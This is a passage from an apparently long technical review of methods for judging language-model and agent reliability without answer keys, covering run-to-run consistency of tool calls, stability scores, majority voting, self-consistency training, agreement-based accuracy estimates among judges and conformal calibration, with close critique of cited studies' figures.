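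To tell good resistance from bad, an experiment must include cases where the agent should change its answer and cases where it should keep it. If the correct answers are known, the researcher can argue for a wrong option when the agent starts with the correct answer, and for the correct option when it starts with a wrong one.

| First answer | The argument supports | If the agent holds | If the agent yields |
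|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A wrong answer | Firmness | Deference |
| Wrong | The correct answer | Stubbornness | Learning |

If the two kinds of case are equally common, an agent that yields in 40% of each has the same overall flip rate, 40%, as one that yields in 10% of the first kind and 70% of the second. The first agent is deferring to whatever it hears, while the second is distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. None of the challenge experiments above covers the whole table. *Who Flips?* covers only the first row, and Saadat and Nemzer started from both correct and wrong answers but never argued for a particular alternative.

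Without labels, the researcher can vary the quality of the argument instead of its conclusion. In separate conversations, the agent might see a bare assertion that the answer is C, a normal-length argument for C with a broken step, and a sound argument for C. An agent that yields equally often to all three is deferring, while one that yields mainly to the sound argument is responding to reasons, though C may still be wrong. Dies and colleagues similarly recommend varying the relevance, reliability and strength of the new information. Someone has to judge which arguments are sound, which can be as hard as answering the question. Invented questions avoid this problem because the researcher can write both a document that settles the answer and a rumor that doesn't. However, an agent may treat real questions differently.

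The researcher can also argue for every alternative. If the agent first answers B, the researcher argues for A, C and D in three separate conversations. If the agent accepts all three and the question has exactly one correct answer, at least two of the new answers are wrong. The researcher can conclude this without knowing the correct answer.

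## Comparing the runs of agents that use tools

An agent that uses tools leaves a record of its actions as well as an answer. The record lists each tool the agent called, such as an email search or a calendar, and the arguments it gave the tool, such as the search terms or the date. Comparing these records across runs can reveal differences that don't appear in the final answers, and it doesn't require an answer key.

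Two runs can reach the same answer by different routes, for example if the agent looks up a fact in one run and guesses it in the other. An early difference can also affect everything after it, because the result of each action becomes part of the input to the next. If two runs start with different search terms, the agent reads different documents in each, and the runs may have little in common from then on. Actions such as refunds may also not be repeatable.

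### Four kinds of agreement between two runs

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave agents office tasks such as finding an email from Acme Corp, looking up a contact named Dave and scheduling a one-hour meeting for March 4 at 3 pm. Suppose two runs of this task go as follows.

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search emails for "Acme Corp" | Search emails for "Acme" |
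| 2 | Look up the contact "Dave" | Search all contacts for "Dave" |
| 3 | Create event: March 4, 3 pm, one hour | Look up the contact "Dave" |
| 4 | – | Create event: March 4, 3 pm, one hour |

Both runs leave the same meeting in the calendar, so they agree on the final result. For an agent that acts, comparing final results is better than comparing the wording of closing messages. Even when Yagubyan's agents called the same tools in the same order, their closing messages were identical less than 5% of the time.

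The two runs call mostly the same tools. Four tools appear in at least one run and three of them appear in both, so the agreement is 75%.

To compare the order of the calls, Yagubyan counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one list of tools into the other:

order agreement = 1 − edits / length of the longer run

Removing the contact search from Run 2 gives Run 1, so the agreement is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

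For arguments, Yagubyan compares the two runs step by step and calculates the share of arguments that match in both name and value. This gives 0 in the example. The search terms differ at step 1, and the extra call in Run 2 shifts its later calls, so steps 2 and 3 compare different tools. If the calls are matched by tool instead, two of the three shared calls are identical. Comparing step by step therefore makes argument agreement look too low whenever one run has an extra step, a weakness Yagubyan acknowledges.

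### Scoring the mix of actions and their cost

Rabanser and colleagues use the same order score, but they also compare how often each run calls each tool. In the example, each tool accounts for a third of the calls in Run 1 and a quarter in Run 2. They compare these shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ × sum of p log₂(p / m) + ½ × sum of q log₂(q / m)

Here p and q are a tool's shares in the two runs, m is the average of p and q, and the sums cover all the tools. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no tools in common. The example gives 0.14, so the agreement is 0.86.

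Across 15 models, with five runs per task, Rabanser and colleagues found much higher agreement on the mix of actions than on their order. They conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary when they take them. With this formula, however, agreement on the mix can't be lower than agreement on the order for any pair of runs, because reordering the calls lowers only the order score. Princeton University's *Methodology* page for the same project uses the square root of the divergence instead, which lowers the mix score in the example to 0.63, below the order score. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the formula.

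The page also says that the project compares actions only among successful runs, because failed runs may vary for unrelated reasons. Identifying successful runs requires labels. A researcher without them could compare all the runs, but the scores would not be comparable with the published ones. The page's formula for outcome consistency gives a score of 0 to any mix of successes and failures, whether the split is four to one or three to two. Rabanser and colleagues have since replaced that formula.

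Their cost score is easier to use without labels. For each resource, such as time, money or number of calls, they divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then average these ratios and calculate

cost consistency = e^(−average ratio)

If an agent uses 10,000 tokens on average with a standard deviation of 5,000, the score for tokens alone is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Resource use varied a great deal on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web browsing and files.

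A higher value is not necessarily better for any of these scores. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with several ways to solve a problem may cope better with obstacles than one that always follows the same path.

### Whether a stable procedure predicts success

Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, for 1,140 runs at a temperature of 1. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B. All the tools were simulations that always gave the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. Agreement averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. Argument agreement was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for the rest.

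Yagubyan then compared these scores with success. When a model's order agreement on a task was at least 0.90, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. The correlation between argument agreement and success was 0.12, which was not significant. Yagubyan concludes that order agreement is a "correctness-free proxy" for reliability, meaning that people can use it without labels.

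Researchers can calculate order agreement without labels, but the evidence that it predicts success comes from scoring all 1,140 runs against a rubric of required tools, expected arguments and expected output. The relation might be weaker or absent on other tasks, and researchers would need labels for at least a sample of those tasks to find out.

The rubric also guarantees some of the relation between order agreement and success. A run counted as correct only if it had called every required tool, so an agent that sometimes skips one will have both lower order agreement and more failures. The rubric checked arguments less strictly. For one task, it checked that the agent had looked up Alice and sent her a message mentioning 3 pm, but not the rest of the wording, so differences there couldn't affect measured success.

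The difference between order and arguments is also uncertain. Agreement in order had a correlation of only 0.32 with success, compared with 0.12 for arguments. With at most 114 combinations of model and task, the figure for arguments has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the true correlation could be almost as high as the one measured for order.

The study compares groups of runs, so it doesn't show that a run that differs from the others is the one that failed. An agent that skips the same required tool in every run fails every time, despite perfect order agreement.

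### When a different argument is a different decision

In medicine, an argument in a tool call can be the dose of a drug. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two models at two temperatures in a clinical experiment, and the least stable combination was Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7. Its orders differed in some way between runs on all 43 tasks where it placed at least one order.

| Difference between runs of the same task | Tasks out of 43 |
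|---|---|
| Some runs placed an order and others didn't | 26 |
| Runs that placed an order differed in its clinical content | 28 |
| Runs sent orders to different addresses on the record server | 12 |

The clinical content included test codes, recorded values, medications and doses. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent an identical referral to both addresses to check whether the difference in address mattered. The server created the referral at one address and rejected it at the other.

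Any count of this kind depends on a rule for when two orders are the same. Choosing the rule takes medical knowledge but doesn't require an answer key. Bellibatlu and colleagues ignored timestamps. They also ignored the text label next to a code, since "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral" had the same code and meant the same procedure. Counting differences in labels would have raised the number of tasks with different clinical content from 28 to 33, and at the lower temperature from 0 to 10 of the 21 tasks with orders.

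These results show that Yagubyan's finding about harmless arguments doesn't apply everywhere, but not that competent agents vary in dangerous ways, because neither model passed every run of any task while changing the clinical content of its orders. Both models were also small and compressed to run on local hardware.

### Using disagreement to flag likely failures

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested more directly whether variation between runs can indicate errors. The agents answered 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. They had tools for searching document titles, reading a document and submitting an answer. Four models each answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

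The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per question. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where the model used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% on questions where it used four or more.

Mehta used this variation to predict whether a model's most common answer was wrong. The AUC ranged from 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. Each figure is for the measure that worked best for that model, which a researcher can't identify without labels. The best measure was the spread of final answers for three of the four models and the number of different action sequences for Gemini.

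Both kinds of variation did better than asking the model how confident it was. On 100 questions with five runs each, agreement between runs had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.74 across three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence.

Comparing only the first few actions was much less useful. In Mehta's experiment, agreement at the second step predicted failure about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.60. Yagubyan recommends checking an agent's first two tool calls against a reference run because 60% of first differences occurred there, but most of the tasks took only two or three calls, which left little room for later differences.

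A simple way to use the signal is to run the agent three times and answer only if all three runs agree.

| Model | Accuracy of a single run | Questions on which three runs agree | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% |

For three models, this raised accuracy to 87–88% while leaving 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini's runs agreed most often, but its accuracy barely improved. A researcher without labels would see only the agreement column and might pick Gemini as the most reliable of the four.

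Answering every question by majority vote among three runs added at most 2 points of accuracy. Mehta attributes the small gain to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, that lead the agent to the same wrong answer in most runs.

Variation between runs also makes single-run comparisons of models unreliable. Mehta simulated 10,000 evaluations by drawing one run per question for each model, and 29.3% of them ranked the four models differently than the full data did. Most of these errors probably swap adjacent models, since the top two are only 1.9 points apart and the bottom two 1.5. The simulations all used the same 200 questions, so a new set of questions would add uncertainty.

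### Separating disagreement from difficulty

Easy questions tend to produce both correct answers and similar runs, so the link between consistency and accuracy could be due to difficulty alone. To check this, Mehta rated each question's difficulty by its average accuracy across all four models and compared consistent and inconsistent cases within each difficulty level. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a model was when it used at most two action sequences than when it used four or more.

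| Questions | Llama | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (132) | +11.2 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +16.5 |
| Medium (32) | +6.7 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +34.3 |
| Hard (36) | −5.6 | +8.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |

On hard questions, consistent behavior went with lower accuracy for three of the models. Part of the reason is the scoring, which marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". With a more forgiving comparison of words, consistent behavior went with higher accuracy in all four comparisons, by 9 to 16 points. But most of the consistent wrong answers were real errors.

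Mehta also found that, after adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. The correlation is weak for GPT-5 and Llama and absent for Claude, though Mehta describes it as remaining after the adjustment. Claude may show no correlation because it was consistent and correct on most questions. Gemini's result is the best evidence here for recording actions as well as answers, since agreement among its final answers was a poor guide to accuracy.

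The adjustment for question difficulty may be too strong, because each model's own results count toward the difficulty rating. It also isn't always necessary, since a signal that a question is hard still helps someone who only wants to decide which answers to check. That signal is less useful for choosing between two answers to equally hard questions.

### Comparing actions after a change in the task

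Repeated runs also provide a baseline for testing whether a change in the task alters what the agent does. Raj and colleagues run an agent several times on the original task and several times on a changed version. They rate the similarity of any two action sequences from 0 to 1, then calculate

difference = average similarity within the original runs + average similarity within the changed runs − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

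If the three averages are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the difference is 0.3. If the change has no effect, the expected difference is 0, however much the agent varies from run to run. This is the same correction for baseline variation as in the tests with reworded questions, multiplied by two.

The method works only with certain similarity measures, and scores based directly on edit distance aren't guaranteed to qualify. Raj and colleagues therefore use a global alignment kernel, which includes every way of lining up the two sequences and gives more weight to those that need fewer edits.

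Raj and colleagues applied simpler scores for the mix and order of tools to several coding and data tasks. In one test, they moved the description of a software bug out of the prompt and into an issue tracker that the agent had to query. For a Codex agent running GPT-5-mini, agreement was 0.97 on the mix of tools but 0.58 on their order. They interpret this as a weakness in sequencing. However, the agent needed extra calls to fetch the description, so even a perfectly reliable agent would have changed its sequence, although the move shouldn't affect the answer.

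Raj and colleagues also checked when the differences occurred by giving more weight to later steps. This raised the Codex agent's order score in the same test from 0.58 to 0.74, so most of its differences came early. On some data tasks, it lowered the score of an OpenHands agent running Kimi-K2 from 0.43 to 0.36. They consider late differences more serious because an agent may reasonably explore at the start. That may hold for coding, where an agent can read files in almost any order, but early differences seem to matter more in search. In Mehta's experiment, Llama was 71.7% accurate on questions where its runs had diverged by the second step and 85.8% accurate on the rest.

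All these scores can miss important differences if they use only the names of tools. A coding agent may do nearly everything through a single tool that runs typed commands, so two runs would look identical even if one edited a file and the other deleted it. Raj and colleagues conclude from their data that comparisons need to include the content of each command.

### Asking an agent to reconsider a finished task

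A self-reflection control is harder to design for an agent with tools, because the agent can look for new information while it reconsiders. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that were sometimes impossible, such as exchanging an item that wasn't in the customer's order. The agent had to judge whether it could complete each task and decline if it couldn't. Just before finishing, it received one neutral request to reconsider.

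In a simulated retail service, an agent running GPT-5.5 corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments and abandoned 2.5% of its correct ones, averaged over six repetitions. The study doesn't describe a control that simply repeated the judgment, so chance may explain some of these changes. If chance explained all of them, corrections and new errors should balance. At these rates, that would happen only if about 4% of the first judgments were wrong. The agent probably made more mistakes than that, since it had fully handled only 33 of 64 impossible tasks in an earlier evaluation. The request to reconsider therefore seems to have had an effect beyond chance.

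However, the agent may not have improved by rethinking. Chen and colleagues note that its second judgment can include evidence gathered after the first. In some tasks, the problem was visible only in the records, for example when an order belonged to a different customer. An agent that hadn't opened those records might do so after the request and immediately correct its judgment. The correction would show that the request prompted a useful check, but not that the agent had reasoned badly from its earlier evidence or that its first judgment was unstable.

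A researcher could separate these explanations by running three versions from the same saved point:

- The agent reconsiders with its tools switched off.
- The agent reconsiders with its tools available.
- The agent can keep using its tools, but the message only tells it to continue.

The difference between the two versions with reconsideration shows how much access to new evidence matters. The last version shows how often the agent would have checked further without being asked to reconsider. If extra runs are too expensive, a researcher can still use the existing records to see whether the agent called a tool between its two judgments, and count revisions with and without new evidence separately.

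The comparison also has to use the same measure before and after the request. Chen and colleagues did this in the retail test but not in a second test on command-line tasks. There, an agent passed the first check if it declined an impossible task, but passed the second only if it also met further conditions, including giving the correct reason. About 13% of the runs that passed the first check failed the second. In some of those runs, the agent may not have changed its answer, because an agent that declined for the same wrong reason both times would count as having got worse.

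## How far stability scores reveal errors

A stability score can replace an answer key only if unstable answers are wrong more often than stable ones. Researchers check this by calculating the score without an answer key, then using one to see how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones.

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on four models with 130 prompts each: 50 grade-school math problems, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 30 instructions with a rule to follow, such as listing three colors in a set format. Each model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. The most common answer counted as the model's answer, and the entropy of the five answers was the stability score. The error counts in the table are calculated from the paper's reported accuracies.

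| Model | Errors: math | Errors: multiple choice | Errors: rules | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 20 | 10 | 0.793 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 18 | 10 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0.643 |

For GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.514 to 0.768, so its stability score may be barely better than guessing. Arana and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o making few errors. The small number of errors explains the width of the interval but doesn't in itself lower the AUC. A more likely reason is that GPT-4o is the only model that made no errors on the rule-following tasks, where the score seems to work best.

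### The high score on rule-following tasks

The AUC was 0.963 for rules, 0.680 for math and 0.656 for multiple choice. The figure for rules isn't comparable with the other two because the software recorded a different kind of "answer". It recorded the final number for math and the letter for multiple choice, but for rules it checked whether the output followed the rule and recorded "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

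That check also defines a correct answer. If most of the five runs are "not satisfied", the model's answer is wrong, and the check shows this without a stability score. A score that used no labels would have to compare the outputs themselves, so two different lists of three colors would count as different answers even if both followed the rule.

The AUC of 0.963 implies that the models rarely broke a rule in all five runs. A model that always breaks a rule has zero entropy, as does one that always follows it, so such errors lower the AUC. If the figure pools all four models, at most two of the 30 rule errors can have occurred in all five runs, because three would have lowered the AUC to 0.95 or less.

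This makes the results on the other tasks look worse. Across all tasks, the five runs agreed on 421 of the 520 combinations of model and prompt, and 40 of those answers (9.5%) were wrong. Of the 99 combinations where the runs disagreed, 61 (62%) were wrong. But if at most two of the 40 unanimous errors came from the rules, at least 38 came from math and multiple choice, where the models made 71 errors in total. So for more than half of the errors on those two tasks, all five runs agreed, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

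Arana and colleagues also report that their score did as well as semantic entropy. As they note, grouping answers by meaning amounts to exact matching when the answers are numbers or letters, so the two methods are nearly the same calculation in this test. The result gives little evidence of how they would compare on free text.

### Declining to answer, and trying again

A system can use the stability score to decide which questions to answer. When the four models answered only if all five runs agreed, they answered 81.0% of prompts, and 90.5% of those answers were correct. Their accuracy across all prompts was about 81%.

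These figures stayed the same for every entropy threshold from 0 to 0.5 because five runs can't produce an entropy between those values. The smallest possible disagreement, four against one, gives just over 0.5, so every threshold in that range accepts only unanimous answers. Arana and colleagues take the unchanged figures as a sign that the threshold needs no careful tuning, but the thresholds they compared all apply the same rule. Raising the threshold to 0.6 also accepts four-to-one splits. The models then answered 94.2% of prompts, but accuracy fell to 84.2%, which implies that a four-to-one majority was right slightly less than half the time. Some of those majorities were runs that broke a rule, so the proportion may be higher on ordinary questions.

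The system can ask the model to try again with step-by-step reasoning instead of declining to answer. Arana and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3% when they retried only the unstable answers, and to 100% when they retried every answer. Retrying only the unstable answers used 22.5% fewer tokens than retrying them all.

The accuracy figures are hard to believe. An accuracy of 92.3% is 480 out of 520, which is the result if the second attempt had corrected all 61 unstable errors without changing any of the 38 correct unstable answers to wrong ones. The 100% would mean that GPT-4o-mini, which got 20 of 50 multiple-choice questions wrong, got all of them right once it reasoned step by step. Arana and colleagues suggest that easy tasks raised the average, but an average of 100% requires a perfect score on every task. The calculation may have counted every second attempt as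 correct. If so, 92.3% is the highest accuracy that repairing unstable answers could achieve, and the real gain is unknown.

### Errors that more runs reinforce

When an agent's most likely answer is wrong, extra runs make that answer look more certain. Suppose an agent gives the wrong answer B in 60% of runs and the right answer C in 40%. The table shows how often B is the most common answer.

| Runs | B is the most common answer |
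|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 21 | 83% |
| 101 | 98% |

Running the agent 101 times and taking the majority answer, instead of taking a single answer, lowers a researcher's chance of getting the right one from 40% to 2%. Repeating all 101 runs and taking the majority again almost always gives the same result.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proves that, as runs accumulate, the most common answer settles on the most probable one, even if its probability is below one half. More runs therefore improve accuracy when the most probable answer is right and reduce it when that answer is wrong.

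Mouzouni's experiments also show how common this is. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered each of 500 MMLU questions and 125 questions about movie recommendations ten times. The following figures are calculated from the published results.

| | MMLU | Movie recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all ten runs agreed | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| Unanimous answers that were wrong | 16% | 21% |
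| Share of all errors that were unanimous | 70% | 79% |

For seven out of ten errors on MMLU, every run gave the same wrong answer. Doubling the number of runs changed little. With 20 runs, the most common answer was wrong on 20.0% of the MMLU questions, compared with 21.2% for a single run, and none of the 20 runs was right on 15.2% of the questions. The answer key may be wrong for some of these. Grade-school math was easier. Only 2.4% of the problems went unsolved in 20 runs, and the error rate fell from 6.4% with one run to 4.6% with 20.

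Using a different model for the second opinion has limited benefit because models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time on a question with four options. As described earlier, Gorbett and colleagues also found shared errors in claims that two models both accepted.

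### Choosing between models

A user might also want to use the score to choose the better model, which is a different task from finding one model's wrong answers.

Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback*, tried this with four older models that sorted texts into categories, such as the type of request a bank customer was making. They compared each model's answers with those of a small program that gives each text the category of the most similar labeled examples, drawn from a 5% sample. They divided the number of texts on which the model and the program agreed by the number on which they disagreed. Across ten datasets, this ratio correlated with accuracy at 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model.

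Those correlations show that each model was more accurate on the datasets where agreement was high, but not that the ratio can rank models on the same dataset. To test that, the researchers picked the model with the highest ratio on each of the ten datasets, and it was the most accurate one on six. However, that model was Gemini 1.5 Flash every time, so always choosing Gemini without measuring anything would have worked equally well. On one dataset, Gemini was nearly 8 points less accurate than the best model.

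In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that more consistent models can be worse. They measured whether a model agrees with itself in two roles. For example, they asked it to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer the rewritten question. They gave such tests to ten models and rescaled the results so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

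They compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. After they adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. They estimated that a consistency score 0.2 higher went with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

The evidence for this is modest. With only ten models, the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.036), and it is much weaker without one of the tests, which used answers with deliberately incomplete reasoning. A model that approves of whatever it is shown might both look consistent and miss what is lacking in its own medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a general tendency to approve.

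The pattern also disappeared within each model, as the medical topics a model answered most consistently weren't the ones where it repeated the most mistakes. This is compatible with the results from repeated runs, where a model's stable answers were more often right than its unstable ones. A stability score may help rank one model's answers but mislead when used to rank different models.

### Training a model to agree with itself

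Training can change a model's stability directly. Researchers can sample several answers to an unlabeled question and reward those that match the most common one. The reward doesn't depend on the right answer, so training makes the most common answer more likely even when it's wrong.

In the example above, where the wrong answer B leads the right answer C by 60% to 40%, such training would push B toward 100%. Pairwise disagreement would fall from 48% to zero, and accuracy on that question from 40% to zero. On a question where the right answer leads by the same margin, accuracy would rise from 60% to 100%. If training did nothing else, a single run would be as accurate as a majority vote had been before training. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU, that would be a gain of about 1 point. The runs would also agree on every question, including the 11% where the ten runs had differed, so every question would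 have the same stability score and the AUC would be 0.5.

In practice, what a model learns from one question also affects its answers to others, so the results can be better or worse than this. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems with the majority answer as the only reward, and the models became more accurate than the original model's majority vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) also saw rapid gains at first, close to those from training with an answer key, but training eventually rewarded confident but wrong answers. At that point, a rising stability score no longer means rising accuracy, and a researcher without labels can't tell when this happens.

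Ordinary training to follow instructions may have a similar effect, as in Liu's comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B.

### Estimating accuracy from three judges

With several judges instead of one, agreement can in principle give an estimate of accuracy. Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no questions with unknown accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one judge doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another.

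Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. For judges 1 and 2, the agreement rate is therefore

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The term 2p − 1 measures how far a judge is above chance. It is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ stand for these terms, and c₁₂ for 2a₁₂ − 1, the three pairs of judges give three equations:

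c₁₂ = d₁d₂, c₁₃ = d₁d₃, c₂₃ = d₂d₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only d₁:

d₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Now suppose that judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

d₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

and d₁ is 0.8. It follows that d₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and d₃ = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. Converting back with p = (1 + d) / 2 gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

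The square root can also be negative, and d₁ = −0.8 gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Judges with these accuracies would agree with one another exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, so the method requires assuming that each judge is better than chance.

The idea is much older than language models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often clinicians made mistakes in assessing the same patients when nobody knew the true answers. Their procedure alternates between estimating the right answers from the clinicians' error rates and estimating the error rates from those answers. It allows more than two possible answers, with different error rates for each. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used agreement rates, as above, to estimate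 the accuracy of machine-learning classifiers.

The estimates need many questions. With 100 questions, an agreement rate near 62% has a standard error of about 5 points. If judges 2 and 3 happened to agree on 57% of the questions instead of 62%, the estimated accuracy of judge 1 would be 102%.

### When the judges make the same mistakes

A larger sample doesn't help if the errors aren't independent. The table applies the same formula to several groups of judges.

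| Judges | True accuracies | Estimated accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| Three copies that make the same mistakes | 70%, 70%, 70% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Two such copies and an independent judge | 70%, 70%, 90% | 100%, 100%, 66% |
| Judges from the first row, but a tenth of the questions fool all three | 81%, 72%, 63% | 90%, 83%, 74% |
| All perfect on the easy half of the questions, 60% accurate on the hard half | 80%, 80%, 80% | 86%, 86%, 86% |

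Three identical copies of a judge always give the same answers, so the formula scores them as perfect, whatever their real accuracy. When two copies are scored alongside one better judge, the better judge gets the lowest score because the copies' answers match each other and its answers differ from theirs.

Less extreme cases matter too. If all three judges share a misconception on just a tenth of the questions, all three estimates are about 10 points too high. The last row contains no shared misconceptions, and the judges' errors on the hard half are independent of each other. But because all three make their mistakes in that half, their errors coincide more often across the whole set than independent errors would. Nearly any realistic set of questions varies in difficulty, so the formula's estimates will usually be too high.

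Platanios and colleagues showed how to estimate both the judges' accuracies and the dependence between their errors by looking for the solution with the least dependence. This works when the dependence is weak. If the judges are identical copies, the solution with the least dependence is that they are all perfect, which fits the agreement rates exactly because they always agree.

There is little reason to expect only weak dependence between language models' errors. Kim and colleagues found that errors were more alike among models with the same architecture or from the same company. Larger, more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A user who picks the three best available models as judges may therefore get the three whose mistakes overlap the most.

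A fourth judge provides a partial check. If the errors are independent, c₁₂ × c₃₄, c₁₃ × c₂₄ and c₁₄ × c₂₃ must all be equal, apart from chance variation. A clear difference proves that the errors are not independent. But four identical copies also pass this check, since every value of c is 1. Corrada-Emmanuel's approach, described earlier, assumes nothing about dependence, but it can only rule out some combinations of accuracies.

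Discussion between the judges makes the problem worse because their answers then depend on one another. It can also hide differences that would have warned of an error. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three agents all recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but explain its effect by three mutually exclusive mechanisms. At least two of the explanations must be wrong, which a count of matching answers would not reveal.

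Wang and Yang measured how closely agents' reasoning matched on questions where at least two of three agents agreed on the answer. On a set of 499 medical questions, one round of debate reduced the share of contradictory reasoning steps from 14.4% to 5.4%, but the reasoning also became less similar (from 0.801 to 0.769 on a scale where identical texts score 1). The drop in contradictions may not be real, because the analysis left out the 14.2% of questions on which no two agents agreed after the debate. Under the most pessimistic assumption about those questions, contradictions would have increased. Either way, accuracy estimates based on agreement should use the answers agents gave before seeing one another's.

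### What a small set of labels adds

None of these methods measures how often a stable answer is wrong, but a reviewer can estimate this directly by labeling a few answers. If the reviewer checks 50 randomly chosen unanimous answers and finds no errors, the error rate among unanimous answers is at most 5.8% with 95% confidence. If five are wrong, the rate is probably between 3% and 22%. The reviewer only has to judge whether each answer is acceptable, without writing an answer key.

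Mouzouni uses labels to turn repeated runs into a formal guarantee, with a technique called conformal prediction:

1. Take a random sample of n questions and run the agent on each one ten times.
2. Merge answers that mean the same thing, and rank them by how often they occur.
3. For each question, use an answer key or a reviewer to find the highest-ranked acceptable answer, and record its rank. If no run gave an acceptable answer, record the rank just after the last one.
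4. Choose a tolerated failure rate α, such as 10%. Sort the n ranks from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
5. For each new question, run the agent ten times and return as many of its top-ranked answers as the threshold allows. If the threshold goes past the last answer, add a flag that the right answer may be missing.

With α at 10%, the system is guaranteed, for at least 90% of new questions on average, either to return an acceptable answer among its candidates or, if no run produced one, to raise the flag. The guarantee holds even for an agent with many stable errors, because those errors appear about as often in the labeled sample as in the new questions and push the threshold up.

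With 500 labeled questions, the position in step 4 is 451. On grade-school math, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on 474 of the 500 questions, so the 451st rank was 1 and the system could return a single answer. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano was right on 450, one too few, so its threshold was 2. When Mouzouni redivided the questions at random, nano's threshold was 1 in 82% of the divisions, so a result this close to the cutoff depends on which questions are in the sample.

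On MMLU, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on 418 of the 500 questions, which also gave a threshold of 2. A threshold of 2 goes past the end of the list when an agent has given only one answer, so the system flagged every unanimous question, 88.6% of the total, although most of those answers were right. The guarantee was still valid, but it no longer helped a user decide which answers to trust.

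In such cases, the more useful result is what Mouzouni calls the reliability level, which is the number of sample questions on which the most common answer was acceptable, divided by n + 1. This is almost exactly the accuracy of a majority vote on the labeled sample. Because it is an estimate, the true accuracy can be lower. The table adds a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence.

| Task for GPT-4.1 | Labeled questions | Reliability level | Lower bound |
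|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 500 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| MMLU | 500 | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Movie recommendations | 125 | 75.4% | 68.9% |
| Programming | 82 | 69.9% | 61.4% |

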